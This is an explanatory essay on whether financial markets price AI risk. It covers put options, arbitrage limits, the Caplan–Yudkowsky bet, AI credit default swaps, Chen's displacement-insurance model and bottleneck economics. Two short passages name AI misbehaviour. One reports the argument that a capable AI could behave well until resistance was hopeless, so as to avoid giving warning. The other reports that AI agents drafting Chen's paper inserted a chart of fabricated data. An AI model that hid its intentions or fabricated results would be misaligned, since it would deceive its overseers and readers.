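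The example counts only half of disasters because of these dangers. That fraction is a guess, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Someone who mainly fears a financial panic might use nine-tenths, while someone who mainly fears a sudden takeover might use a fraction close to zero.

### Paying to wait

Someone who correctly predicts a disaster can still lose money by betting on it too early. Suppose a bet costs $10,000 a year and pays $200,000 if the disaster happens. After twenty years, the payout would only return what the buyer had spent. If he could have earned 5% a year on the money, he would only break even by the fourteenth payment, and ten years of waiting would cost him about $132,000, including the lost returns.

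Funds that bet on turbulence instead of falling prices have the same problem. One fund holding futures on the expected size of share-price swings lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. The Covid panic of 2020 only returned it to its value of about three and a half years earlier, so to profit, a buyer had to predict both the panic and roughly when it would come.

Most exchange-traded options on individual shares and funds expire within about three years. Someone who expects a disaster at an unknown time in the next 4 to 20 years will therefore have to keep buying new options at the current price. If early signs of danger raise the price of the example put from 1 to 3, the chance of a crash needed for a new buyer to break even on average rises from 5% to 15%. Someone who already owns the put gains from the higher price, but only until the put expires.

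A long-dated put avoids frequent renewal, but it may pay nothing if shares boom before a disaster. Suppose AI profits lift the fund from 100 to 300 before a disaster cuts it by 60%, to 120. A put set at 60 when the fund was worth 100 pays nothing, because the fund is still above 60. Someone who renewed every year at 60% of the fund's value would by then own a put set at 180, which would pay 60. Yearly renewal therefore keeps the protection in line with the fund's value, but it exposes the buyer to rising premiums, which a long-dated put avoids.

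A short seller would fare worst. If he sold the fund at 100 and it rose to 300, he would have lost 200, twice what he received for the shares. His broker would have demanded more cash as the price rose and closed his position when he ran out. Even if he had held on until the crash, he would have bought back at 120 and lost 20. Buying puts, as Cowen advises, avoids this danger, but following the broader slogan that pessimists should short the market does not.

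Many people who fear an AI disaster expect a boom first. They fear AI because they think it will be very capable, which could also earn its owners a great deal of money, so some of them own AI shares as a hedge. In some of their scenarios, people lose control gradually while company profits keep rising, and put options on those companies never pay out.

### Why informed traders may leave a wrong price alone

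The limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. If shares were too expensive given the danger from AI, funds that understood the danger might be expected to sell them until the price was right, but these limits can prevent that.

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny emphasized that specialist traders mostly invest other people's money. Clients can't easily judge a trading strategy, so they judge the trader by recent returns. If a mispricing grows, the trader loses money and clients withdraw funds just when the opportunity is best.

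In a simple example of their model, an asset is worth 1, and everyone will learn this in the final period. Mistaken pessimists would push its price down to 0.7, but a fund that knows the true value invests all its capital of 0.2 and holds the price at 0.9. Then the pessimism deepens, and without the fund the price would be 0.6. The fund loses money, and its clients withdraw 0.2 for every 1 it loses. The price falls to about 0.76, and the fund's capital shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.16.

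When the price falls from 0.9 to 0.76, an investor who waits for the truth to come out stands to gain 31% instead of 11%, but the fund now has to sell some of its holding to pay clients who are leaving.

A fund that short-sells overpriced AI shares loses money if they go on rising. Its clients then leave, and it has to buy back shares, which pushes the price up further. Buying puts instead would limit the losses but produce a long series of bad years, which clients also dislike.

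In the model, an asset's true value eventually becomes known, and traders who have kept their positions make a profit. Extinction would prevent that final payoff, so a trader could profit only if other investors changed their minds beforehand, as Yudkowsky argued about bonds. Professionals therefore have even less reason to make share prices reflect this danger than to correct an ordinary pricing error.

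These limits don't excuse an individual who invests his own savings from betting. He has no clients who might withdraw their money, and if professionals can't correct the price, he can buy underpriced protection for longer. Cowen's reply that mispricing is a reason to buy therefore holds for someone with a small private budget, provided that the put is underpriced for the disasters in which he could collect. But if informed traders can't move prices very far, steady share prices are poor evidence that AI is safe, which weakens Cowen's own position.

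### Bets paid in advance

If the optimist pays first, the pessimist does not have to collect after extinction. In January 2017, Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

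Financially, this bet is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Doubling in 13 years requires growth of about 5.5% a year after inflation (2^(1/13) − 1).

Whether the deal is good for the borrower depends on r, the real interest rate he would pay on another loan. If p is the chance of doom, the expected repayment is worth (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)¹³ today. He would be indifferent at the value of p that makes this equal to 100.

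| Real rate on another loan | Chance of doom by 2030 at which the borrower breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The bet implies 50-50 odds only for someone who could otherwise borrow at a real rate of zero, though people often read it that way without this condition. Anyone carrying a credit-card balance should have welcomed Caplan's terms even if he thought AI completely harmless.

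Yudkowsky and Caplan could both have gained from the bet, by their own estimates, even if they had agreed on the chance of doom. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 4%, he would gain at any chance above 17%. If Caplan could otherwise earn 2% and trusted Yudkowsky to pay, he would gain at any chance below 35%. Both would therefore have accepted the bet if they had put the chance at 20%. In fact they disagreed enormously, but readers know this from their writing and could not have inferred it from the terms of the bet.

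The bet was also for only a hundred dollars, which someone might reasonably spend on a joke or some publicity. Yudkowsky's motives were not purely financial. He joked that he was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

Larger bets of this kind require more trust. The borrower gains from the bet only if he spends the money before the disaster he expects. If he keeps it in the bank so that he can repay it, he gains only the interest and must also find another $100. But an optimist who lends a large sum to someone who plans to spend it all has good reason to worry about getting it back. The two sides could delay repayment until the borrower has had time to earn the money, or the lender could demand a house as security. Either arrangement closely resembles an ordinary loan, which the borrower could get from a bank instead.

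Some people who fear disaster have suggested betting on something that makes survival more likely, such as a government moratorium on new data centres. A bet that the moratorium will pass pays out in a future where the buyer expects to live longer and can use the money. But the odds depend mostly on politics. The buyer may also accept poor odds because he values money more in that future, so other people would learn little from his bet about how likely he thinks disaster is.

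### What protection against AI losses cost in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many investors were buying protection against the risk that AI companies would disappoint their shareholders and lenders, rather than the risk that AI would cause a disaster. Much of this protection took the form of credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss on a named company's bonds if the company fails to pay its debts. Traders quote the fee, called the spread, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a spread of 288 means paying $2.88 a year to protect $100 of bonds.

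That was the price for Oracle, the cloud-computing company, in mid-October, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reports that it was 322 a few days later, more than double its level at the start of the year.

The table converts the October spreads into rough chances of default. It uses the traders' convention that bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, so the yearly chance is about the spread divided by 0.6.

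| Company | Five-year spread, basis points | Yearly cost of protecting $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (data centres) | about 1,090 | $1.82 million at the start, then $500,000 a year | about 60% |
| SoftBank (AI investor) | 424 | $424,000 | 30% |
| Oracle | 322 | $322,000 | 24% |
| SpaceX | 226 | $226,000 | 17% |
| Meta | 108 | $108,000 | 9% |
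| Nvidia | 101 | $101,000 | 8% |

These percentages are almost certainly higher than the chances that investors had in mind. Protection that pays in bad times sells for more than its expected payout, for the same reason that puts do. Sellers also charged extra because so many people wanted to buy at once. None of the companies whose swaps had risen had defaulted or signalled that it might (Reuters, *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?*, 2026).

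CoreWeave was a special case because it was losing money and owed nearly $50 billion. Reuters found its bonds due in 2032 trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Protecting $10 million of its debt for just the first year cost $2.32 million, which is too high a price for insurance against a remote event.

Trading in swaps on seven large companies, including Oracle, Meta and Nvidia, averaged more than $9 billion a week in September, up from less than $2 billion in July, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Hedgeweek. AI-related borrowing had reached $466 billion so far in 2026, compared with $101 billion over the same months of 2025, so there was much more debt to insure.

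Some buyers of the swaps were bond investors protecting their holdings, while others owned shares and had rarely used swaps before. In *市场真慌了？* (2026), the Chinese financial news service 财联社 quotes Jim Caron of Morgan Stanley Investment Management, who calls the swaps a cheap hedge for people exposed to technology shares. 中财网's *2008年再现？* (2026) reports that Manish Kabra of the French bank Société Générale considered puts on the largest cloud companies extremely expensive. It also reports that traders at Goldman Sachs saw some buyers speculating with borrowed money, some exploiting gaps between swap and bond prices, and some protecting stakes in private AI companies.

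By November even technology executives were looking for protection, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* (2026). EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall* (2026) reports that contracts linked to the price of computing capacity were also attracting interest.

Actual puts can be very different from the one that pays 20 to 1. EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026) describes an investor who bought 20,000 puts on a fund of chip-company shares. The puts had a strike price of $380, about 8% below the fund's price, and lasted until September 2027. Each contract normally covers 100 shares, so the investor paid $46.50 a share, about 11% of the fund's price, for ten months of protection.

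If this investor holds the puts until they expire, he breaks even only if the fund has fallen to $333.50, about 19% below its price when he bought. If the fund halves, he gets back 3.7 times what he paid, and if every chip company in it becomes worthless, about 8 times. Puts with a much lower strike price would cost less and could pay 20 to 1, but they would protect him only against a much rarer crash. Nobody outside the trade knows whether he was betting on a fall or protecting chip shares he already owned.

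The default swaps offer some support for Cowen's claim that protection can pay before the final disaster. Someone who bought $10 million of protection on Oracle in January, at a spread of 144 basis points, would have paid about $115,000 in fees by mid-October. They could then have sold the contract for roughly $600,000, even though Oracle had not missed a payment, because other investors had become more worried while the market was still open.

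But the buyers quoted in these reports were worried about debt, interest rates and doubtful profits. An AI company can default because it built too many data centres for systems that never hurt anyone. It can also earn excellent profits from a system that later causes a catastrophe, in which case its swaps would stay cheap until very late. Public warnings of extinction, including Hubinger's, appeared in September, when swap trading reached $9 billion a week, and may have added to the general nervousness. But Oracle's spread doesn't show how likely the buyers thought extinction was.

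Investors can buy almost no protection against an AI disaster itself. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds that would release money after a defined AI disaster, rather than after a fall in AI shares. The Hindustan Times headline *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* (September 2026) expresses a common view that trading can't protect investors from a superintelligent system with harmful goals.

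### How much warning would there be?

Cowen and his critics mostly disagree about how much time would pass between visible trouble and collapse. Cowen thinks most disasters would leave enough time for investors to become frightened and for put options to pay off. Yudkowsky thinks AI could become lethal before investors had noticed much. An AI that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until resistance was hopeless, so it might deliberately give no warning.

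In the earlier example, disaster had a 2% yearly chance. At those odds, each dollar spent on the put would return 40 cents on average even if every disaster came with plenty of warning, so a buyer who cares only about average profit would lose money. For someone whose consumption would halve in a disaster, and who would then value money eight times as much, the put is worth buying only if the interval is long enough to collect in at least 31% of disasters.

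An owner can sell a put on an American exchange in seconds and normally has the money the next business day, so a week of panic would be long enough to collect if markets stayed open. The money may still do the owner little good if the interval lasts only a week. A few days might be enough to leave a city or buy food, but not to fund research that might prevent the disaster or to support a family through a long depression.

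An investor who buys a put as a bet on disaster also has to decide when to sell it. Suppose the put has risen from 1 to 4 after a serious AI accident. If he sells, he gives up most of the possible payout and has no protection if things get worse, but if he waits for 20, the exchange may close or the panic may pass. The less time he expects to have to sell at a profit, the earlier he should sell, and the less he can count on the full payout that made the put look attractive.

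Someone who holds puts because he fears disaster would also benefit from false alarms, since puts pay when investors are frightened, whether or not they have good reason to be. His best outcome would be a panic that ended with everyone alive and the banks open. If several false alarms came before a disaster, the puts could pay more than once. Cowen's case is stronger in such a world than the example allows, because the example counts only genuine disasters.

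Even a long interval helps only if share prices are low during it. Companies in the index might make record profits through years of growing unemployment, cyberattacks and political conflict that almost everyone would recognise as trouble. A worried person who expects that kind of decline should spend very little on puts. Someone who expects an early accident that frightens investors and closes data centres but leaves the banks working should take Cowen's advice.

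## The view that AI shares are insurance against AI

Owning AI shares might help someone who loses his job to AI while share prices climb, whereas a put option would not. If AI shifts income from workers and older firms to the companies that own it, a displaced worker with shares in those companies recovers some of his lost income. Investors who worry about this should be willing to pay extra for AI shares, so fear of AI could make the shares expensive.

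### Losing out to companies that don't exist yet

The idea is older than the current AI boom. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, modelled an economy in which innovation cuts existing firms' profits and devalues older workers' skills. Much of the gain goes to the people who start new firms. Today's workers and shareholders would like to own part of those firms in advance, but they can't make a contract with future founders who are still at school. The three economists call this danger displacement risk.

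Most existing shares protect investors poorly against losses from innovation, because the shares lose value at the same time as their owners' skills do. Investors therefore demand a higher return on shares in general. Growth companies, whose shares are expensive because investors expect them to expand, lose less from innovation on average than value companies, whose shares are cheap. Because growth shares offer some insurance, investors accept a lower return on them. This would help explain why value shares have historically returned more.

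The evidence includes data on consumption as well as share prices. Gârleanu and colleagues used differences in consumption between generations to estimate the size of the risk. Kogan wrote in HuffPost that these differences are linked to the gap between the returns on growth and value shares, as the theory predicts.

Innovation doesn't always hurt workers, though. In another model, Kogan and his co-authors assumed that new technology built into machinery benefits workers and harms the shareholders of existing firms. Applying displacement risk to AI therefore requires the extra assumption that AI will reduce both the wages of people who buy shares and the profits of older companies.

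### Chen's model, step by step

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* makes that assumption in a model with nine parameters. A "singularity" here is a sudden, dramatic improvement in AI productivity that displaces the typical investor's income from work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Yearly chance of a singularity | 0.1% to 1% |
| ξ | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | 0% to 20% |
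| η | Jump in total consumption if people survive | 50% |
| φ | Fraction of its share of consumption that the household keeps | 0.5 |
| θ | AI companies' share of all dividends beforehand | 15% |
| Δθ | Fraction of other companies' share that AI companies take | 20% |
| γ | Risk aversion | 4 |
| β | Weight on next year's satisfaction, relative to this year's | 0.96 |
| g | Ordinary yearly growth | 2% |

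After a singularity that people survive, the household consumes 25% less, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 0.75⁻⁴ = 3.16 times as much to it.

AI companies' share of dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so each dollar of AI dividends becomes (0.32/0.15) × 1.5 = $3.20. Other companies' share falls from 85% to 68%, and each dollar of their dividends grows to $1.20, more slowly than the economy.

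To turn this into prices, let A be what an investor would pay now for next year's dividend, as a multiple of this year's:

**A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 3.16 × dividend growth]**

Here dividend growth is 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for the others. If A is the same every year, all future dividends together are worth A/(1 − A) times the current dividend.

With no chance of a singularity, A is 0.96 × 1.02⁻³ = 0.9046, and every share trades at 9.5 times its dividend. With a 0.5% yearly chance and no extinction, the bracket for non-AI shares is 0.995 + 0.005 × 3.16 × 1.2 = 1.0140. A is then 0.9173, and these shares trade at 11.1 times their dividends.

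For AI shares, the bracket is 0.995 + 0.005 × 3.16 × 3.2 = 1.0456, which gives a price of about 17.5 times dividends. This is too high, because the formula assumes that every singularity multiplies AI dividends by 3.2. After the first one, AI companies receive 32% of all dividends, so a second would multiply theirs by only 2.1. When Chen allows for this, the price falls to 15.5 times dividends, 40% above the price of other shares.

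| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Other shares, times dividends | AI shares, times dividends | Ratio of AI shares to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 11.1 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 10.6 | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 12.3 | 21.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 13.3 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 12.0 | 20.5 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because the insurance pays nobody if everyone dies. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities are fatal, the yearly chance of one that people survive is 0.8%. The ratio is then 1.7, the same as for a 0.8% chance with no extinction risk. The gap narrows because survivable displacement is less likely, and the added extinction risk hardly matters. This is consistent with Andrews and Farboodi, who found that extinction risk can't change the price of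 one asset relative to another that pays on the same date.

Investors would pay part of the 40% premium even if they didn't fear a singularity, because AI dividends would grow faster after one. If an extra unit of consumption were worth the same afterwards as before, AI shares would trade at about 10.6 times dividends and other shares at 9.6, a premium of 11%. The rest depends on how much poorer investors expect to be. If the singularity cut household consumption by 10% instead of 25%, the total premium would be 17%.

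### Why households can't simply buy more insurance

A household worried about AI can protect itself by buying more AI shares, but this is harder when many households do it, because the supply is limited and their demand drives up the price. Markets in the model are incomplete because households can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

If they could buy all of these and hedge completely, their consumption would rise by 50% in a singularity, along with everyone else's. Under the approximate formula, AI shares would then be priced at 9.3 times dividends and other shares at 9.1. Both ratios are slightly below the 9.5 for shares in a world without singularities, because people who expect to be richer have less use for extra money.

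Private AI companies can go public. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, as the AI blogger Zvi noted that day in *AI #195*. Households could then invest in a leading AI company that had been closed to them, which should slightly reduce the premium on other AI shares. But buyers at the public offering get none of the gains that founders and early investors had already made, and households still can't invest in companies that don't exist yet.

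Cost is another obstacle. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and expects a singularity to take away $15,000 of it. Each dollar of AI dividends would rise by $2.20, so the household would need shares that now pay about $6,800 a year to make up the loss. At 15.5 times dividends, these would cost around $106,000, more than most American households own in shares of any kind.

The model's typical household both depends on wages and sets share prices. In the United States, however, the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares, which weakens the model. If AI raised these households' wealth by more than it reduced their pay, they would have little reason to pay extra for insurance. The model only works if some investors are rich enough to move prices but still afraid of losing a quarter of their consumption. Well-paid lawyers and software engineers may fit this description,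 but nobody knows how much of the market they account for.

### Could the government provide the insurance instead?

Chen considers taxing the consumption of AI's owners after a singularity and giving the proceeds to the household. The government wastes part of the money, and the wasted fraction grows with the tax rate.

Suppose the household starts with 70% of total consumption. The singularity makes the economy 1.5 times as large but cuts the household's share to 35%, with the other 65% going to the owners. Without a tax, the household's consumption falls by 25%. A 30% tax on the owners, with 15% of the revenue wasted, moves 16.6% of the total to the household and raises its share to 51.6%. Its consumption is then about 11% higher than before the singularity.

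A larger singularity makes government waste easier to bear. If total consumption rises tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, its consumption halves. A 30% tax would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times the original level, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue.

A believable promise of such transfers should lower the price of AI shares even if the listed companies paid none of the tax. In the smaller singularity, the approximate formula puts AI shares only about 7% above the rest once the transfer is in place. But the promise may be hard to believe, because a future government would have to tax people who had just become enormously rich, and a household in a country with few AI owners would depend on a foreign government's generosity.

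The paper also argues that households that can't insure themselves may want to stop AI even when it would probably benefit them. In its example, 70% of survivable singularities are good for the household, yet a very cautious household (risk aversion of 10) would give up 1% of its consumption forever to prevent them all.

This argument, Proposition 3, is wrong as written, as Chen acknowledges in his preface. The extension gives extinction a value of zero, but its formula for satisfaction gives every possible life a negative value, so it ranks extinction above survival. Chen says he should have asked the AI agents to leave out extinction, and that the result holds without it.

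### Insurance or expected profits?

The AI agents' other mistakes are a reason to check the paper carefully. Early drafts, for example, opened with a chart of fabricated data until an automated test caught it. The error in Proposition 3 doesn't affect the share prices, which anyone can recalculate from the formula. But checking the arithmetic can't establish that investors are actually buying AI shares as insurance.

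The paper makes one comparison with real markets. Since 2015, the Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Chen calls this broadly consistent with the model but notes that the Nasdaq contains many companies that have little to do with AI, that the S&P 500 contains many AI companies, and that some of the difference reflects faster growth in earnings. The model's price levels are also unrealistically low, since American shares have recently traded at well over 50 times dividends, far above any figure in the table.

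Optimism about profits could explain the high prices of AI shares even if buyers don't fear AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who pays a high price for such a company must expect much larger profits later. The price doesn't show whether buyers expect to be comfortable or out of work when those profits arrive.

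The two explanations also overlap. An AI share is insurance only if the company makes money when AI displaces people, so doubts about future profits also reduce the value of the insurance. This makes it harder to use bad news about AI companies to tell the explanations apart. For example, AI shares fell sharply in October 2026 as investors reconsidered valuations and the cost of financing data centres, which is consistent with both explanations.

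Returns provide a clearer test. In the example with a 0.5% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares return about 8.6% in a year without one, and other shares return 11.2%. The 2.6-point difference is the price of the insurance. In the year of a singularity, AI shares roughly triple in value and other shares gain about a third. AI shares should therefore lag in most years, but over the past decade they have returned more than other shares.

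A supporter of the insurance view can reply that investors were becoming more afraid. An increase in the yearly chance of a singularity from zero to about 0.6% would raise the price of AI shares by half relative to other shares. This explanation is possible, but it works only while fear is growing. Once fear levels off, AI shares should lag other shares. If they keep beating other shares for many years, without either rising fear or a singularity, the insurance view will look wrong.

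Records of who owns AI shares would help more quickly. If people buy these shares as insurance, those whose jobs are exposed to AI should hold more of them than equally rich people in safer jobs, and should buy more when they become worried about their pay. If the biggest buyers are people who already earn more when AI succeeds, optimism is the better explanation. Researchers could also repeat Gârleanu and colleagues' test by checking whether exposed workers cut their spending when AI shares do better than the rest of the market.

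News about transfers would also help test the insurance view. If a government credibly promised to support displaced workers without taxing listed companies, the insurance view predicts that AI shares would fall relative to others, while a view based only on profits predicts no obvious change.

### People who fear AI and own it

Chen's model leaves out a reason for some investors to hold AI shares. A donor who wants to fund AI safety research may need the most money if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do best. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has made a similar argument about charities that own shares in the industries they oppose.

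Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known investor to combine warnings about AI with large bets on it. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade and warned that people might fail to control it. He then started a hedge fund with the same name. According to Fortune (2026), its early backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both now work on AI at Meta, and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe.

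The fund's filing for March 2026 looks more complicated than a simple bet on AI. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $13.68 billion of reported securities, including puts on Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and most other large AI chip companies. Bankless lists $879 million of shares in Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and more than a million shares in Sandisk, a memory company. Such filings report a put at the value of the shares it covers rather than what it cost, and they omit short sales and private holdings, so they reveal little about the fund's overall position.

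AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) explains that the fund was also shorting software shares because it believed AI would reduce those companies' profits. Buying the expected winners and shorting the expected losers is a concentrated bet on displacement. Short positions often protect a fund when the shares it owns fall, but these were a second bet on the same outcome. If investors began to doubt AI, the fund could lose on both positions as its hardware shares fell and the software shares recovered.

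The strategy gained 439% in the first half of 2026, but the fund had borrowed heavily. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, puts its debt at three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. With three dollars of debt for each dollar of capital, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the investor's capital. In July, several large memory shares fell by 30%, and the banks demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel for more than 10% below their market value. The fund lost 67% that month, and its capital shrank from $45 billion at its peak to about $10 billion.

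Borrowing to buy AI shares is a bad way to insure against AI. Someone who expects AI to take his income in 2028 needs to still hold his shares after a bad month in 2026. If he bought them with borrowed money, a fall in their price can wipe him out before then, even if he is right about AI. Borrowing makes more sense for an investor who expects very large profits and wants as much of them as possible.

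In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028 and said that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way there, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The Chinese site Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that he expects the leading AI companies' combined revenue to exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and that professional investors expected $120 billion to $200 billion. Anyone who believed his revenue forecast would have reason to buy AI shares even if they had no fear of AI.

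Aschenbrenner also expects gold and property to lose value. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Panageas and Garleanu, 2017) concluded that commercial property and commodities help investors hedge against displacement. If he is right, displaced workers have fewer places to put their savings, and AI shares become more valuable as insurance.

His household probably has little need for this insurance. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so an AI boom would probably increase the family's income even without the fund. Friedman and Gross are in a similar position. Some of the fund's other clients may have invested because they feared for their jobs or businesses, but the filings don't identify them.

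Since the July losses, the fund has stopped borrowing and short selling. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held call options, which profit when a share rises above a set price, on Sandisk, Bloom Energy and the data-centre company Nebius. A call is closer to insurance than a share bought with borrowed money is, because the buyer can lose only the price of the option. But the largest holding in the filing was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian data-centre company whose shares fell by 58% in October. An investor insuring against a change in the whole economy would have spread the money more widely.

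## The view that bottlenecks will hold down AI's returns

AI shares can replace a displaced worker's income only if AI companies earn a lot once their systems become very capable. Bottlenecks may keep those earnings low. A bottleneck is a task or input that limits total output however much the others improve, so a capable system adds little value if the work around it stays slow.

A programmer might spend half her week writing code and the other half finding out what customers want, testing and getting approval. If AI makes the coding instant, she can spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many projects. Improving the AI's coding can't raise her output any further, because coding already takes no time. If AI instead makes coding ten times as fast, each project takes 55% as long and she finishes 1.8 times as many, which is most of the possible gain. In general, if AI makes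 a fraction s of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level.

The amount of code a company writes is therefore a poor measure of its progress. Readers discussing a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers noted that, under these assumptions, useful code can't more than double either. A company that writes eight times as much code as before has either eased its other bottlenecks or written a lot of code it doesn't need.

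### Why the scarcest task decides

Most work is more flexible than this, because people can partly make up for less of one task with more of another. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity production function:

**Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

- Y is total output.
- Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done.
- αᵢ is the weight of task i, and the weights add up to 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At zero, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions.

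With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). If both tasks are at 1, output is 1. Raising the first to 10 raises output to 1.82, and raising it to a million leaves output just under 2. But if the first stays at 10 and the second falls from 1 to 0.5, output drops from 1.82 to 0.95. Whenever σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so the term for a plentiful task shrinks towards zero and the scarce tasks determine the total. When σ is 1 or above, enough of a single task can raise output without limit.

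Income also moves to the scarce task. When the first task becomes ten times as plentiful, its share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Its sellers earn a third of what they did before, even though they supply ten times as much, while sellers of the unchanged task earn more than three times what they did before.

The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that were hard to improve took a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to a simulated economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing almost all tasks, yet their owners' share of income levels off at about a third, and workers keep the rest. Automating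 new tasks raises the owners' share, but the growing stock of machines makes machine output cheaper, which lowers their share.

This balance requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the owners' share can approach 100%.

### What seventy years of automation imply

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth. Since 1950, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had kept improving their machines but given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared.

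The two economists set σ at 0.3 and asked how much perfect AI would add to output. Software is about 2% of the economy, so making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by only 0.9%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19% (their draft says 18%).

That second figure holds the amount of other work constant, as if the displaced office workers contributed nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be much larger.

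| Elasticity σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.48 times |
| 0.5 | 1.50 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The choice of σ matters even more. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because one review of many studies found that to be the average elasticity between capital and labour, but other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these estimates are upper limits for σ because they include companies' freedom to automate more tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated that bottlenecks would block a massive rise in output only if σ were below about a third. Jones and Tonetti's value is just below that threshold, so a modest error in σ, which nobody can observe directly, would change the conclusion.

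The history of computers supports a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed at around 2% a year. Computers' share of business income rose to 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, as the formula predicts for something that has become very cheap. In dollars, though, that income has roughly doubled since 2000, because the economy has nearly tripled before adjusting for inflation.

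Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, allowing automation to speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Simulated incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

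These results depend on a very uncertain estimate of which tasks companies had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1.

### When automation makes human work more valuable

The failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although nearly everything else on board worked. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) modelled jobs with the same weakness. In their model, the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one task done badly lowers the quality of the whole job. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

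For example, if a worker does each of ten tasks at 90% of perfect quality, the finished product has 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of its potential value. If a machine then does five of the tasks at 99%, and the worker uses the time saved to raise the other five to 95%, the product reaches 74% of its potential value. Any further improvement in her work is worth twice as much as before, because it multiplies a product worth twice as much.

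Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They conclude that popular measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, exaggerate displacement. But a worker's advantage lasts only while machines can't do her remaining tasks, and it raises her pay only if few other people can do them. Her employer has no need to pay more if many displaced workers could take her place.

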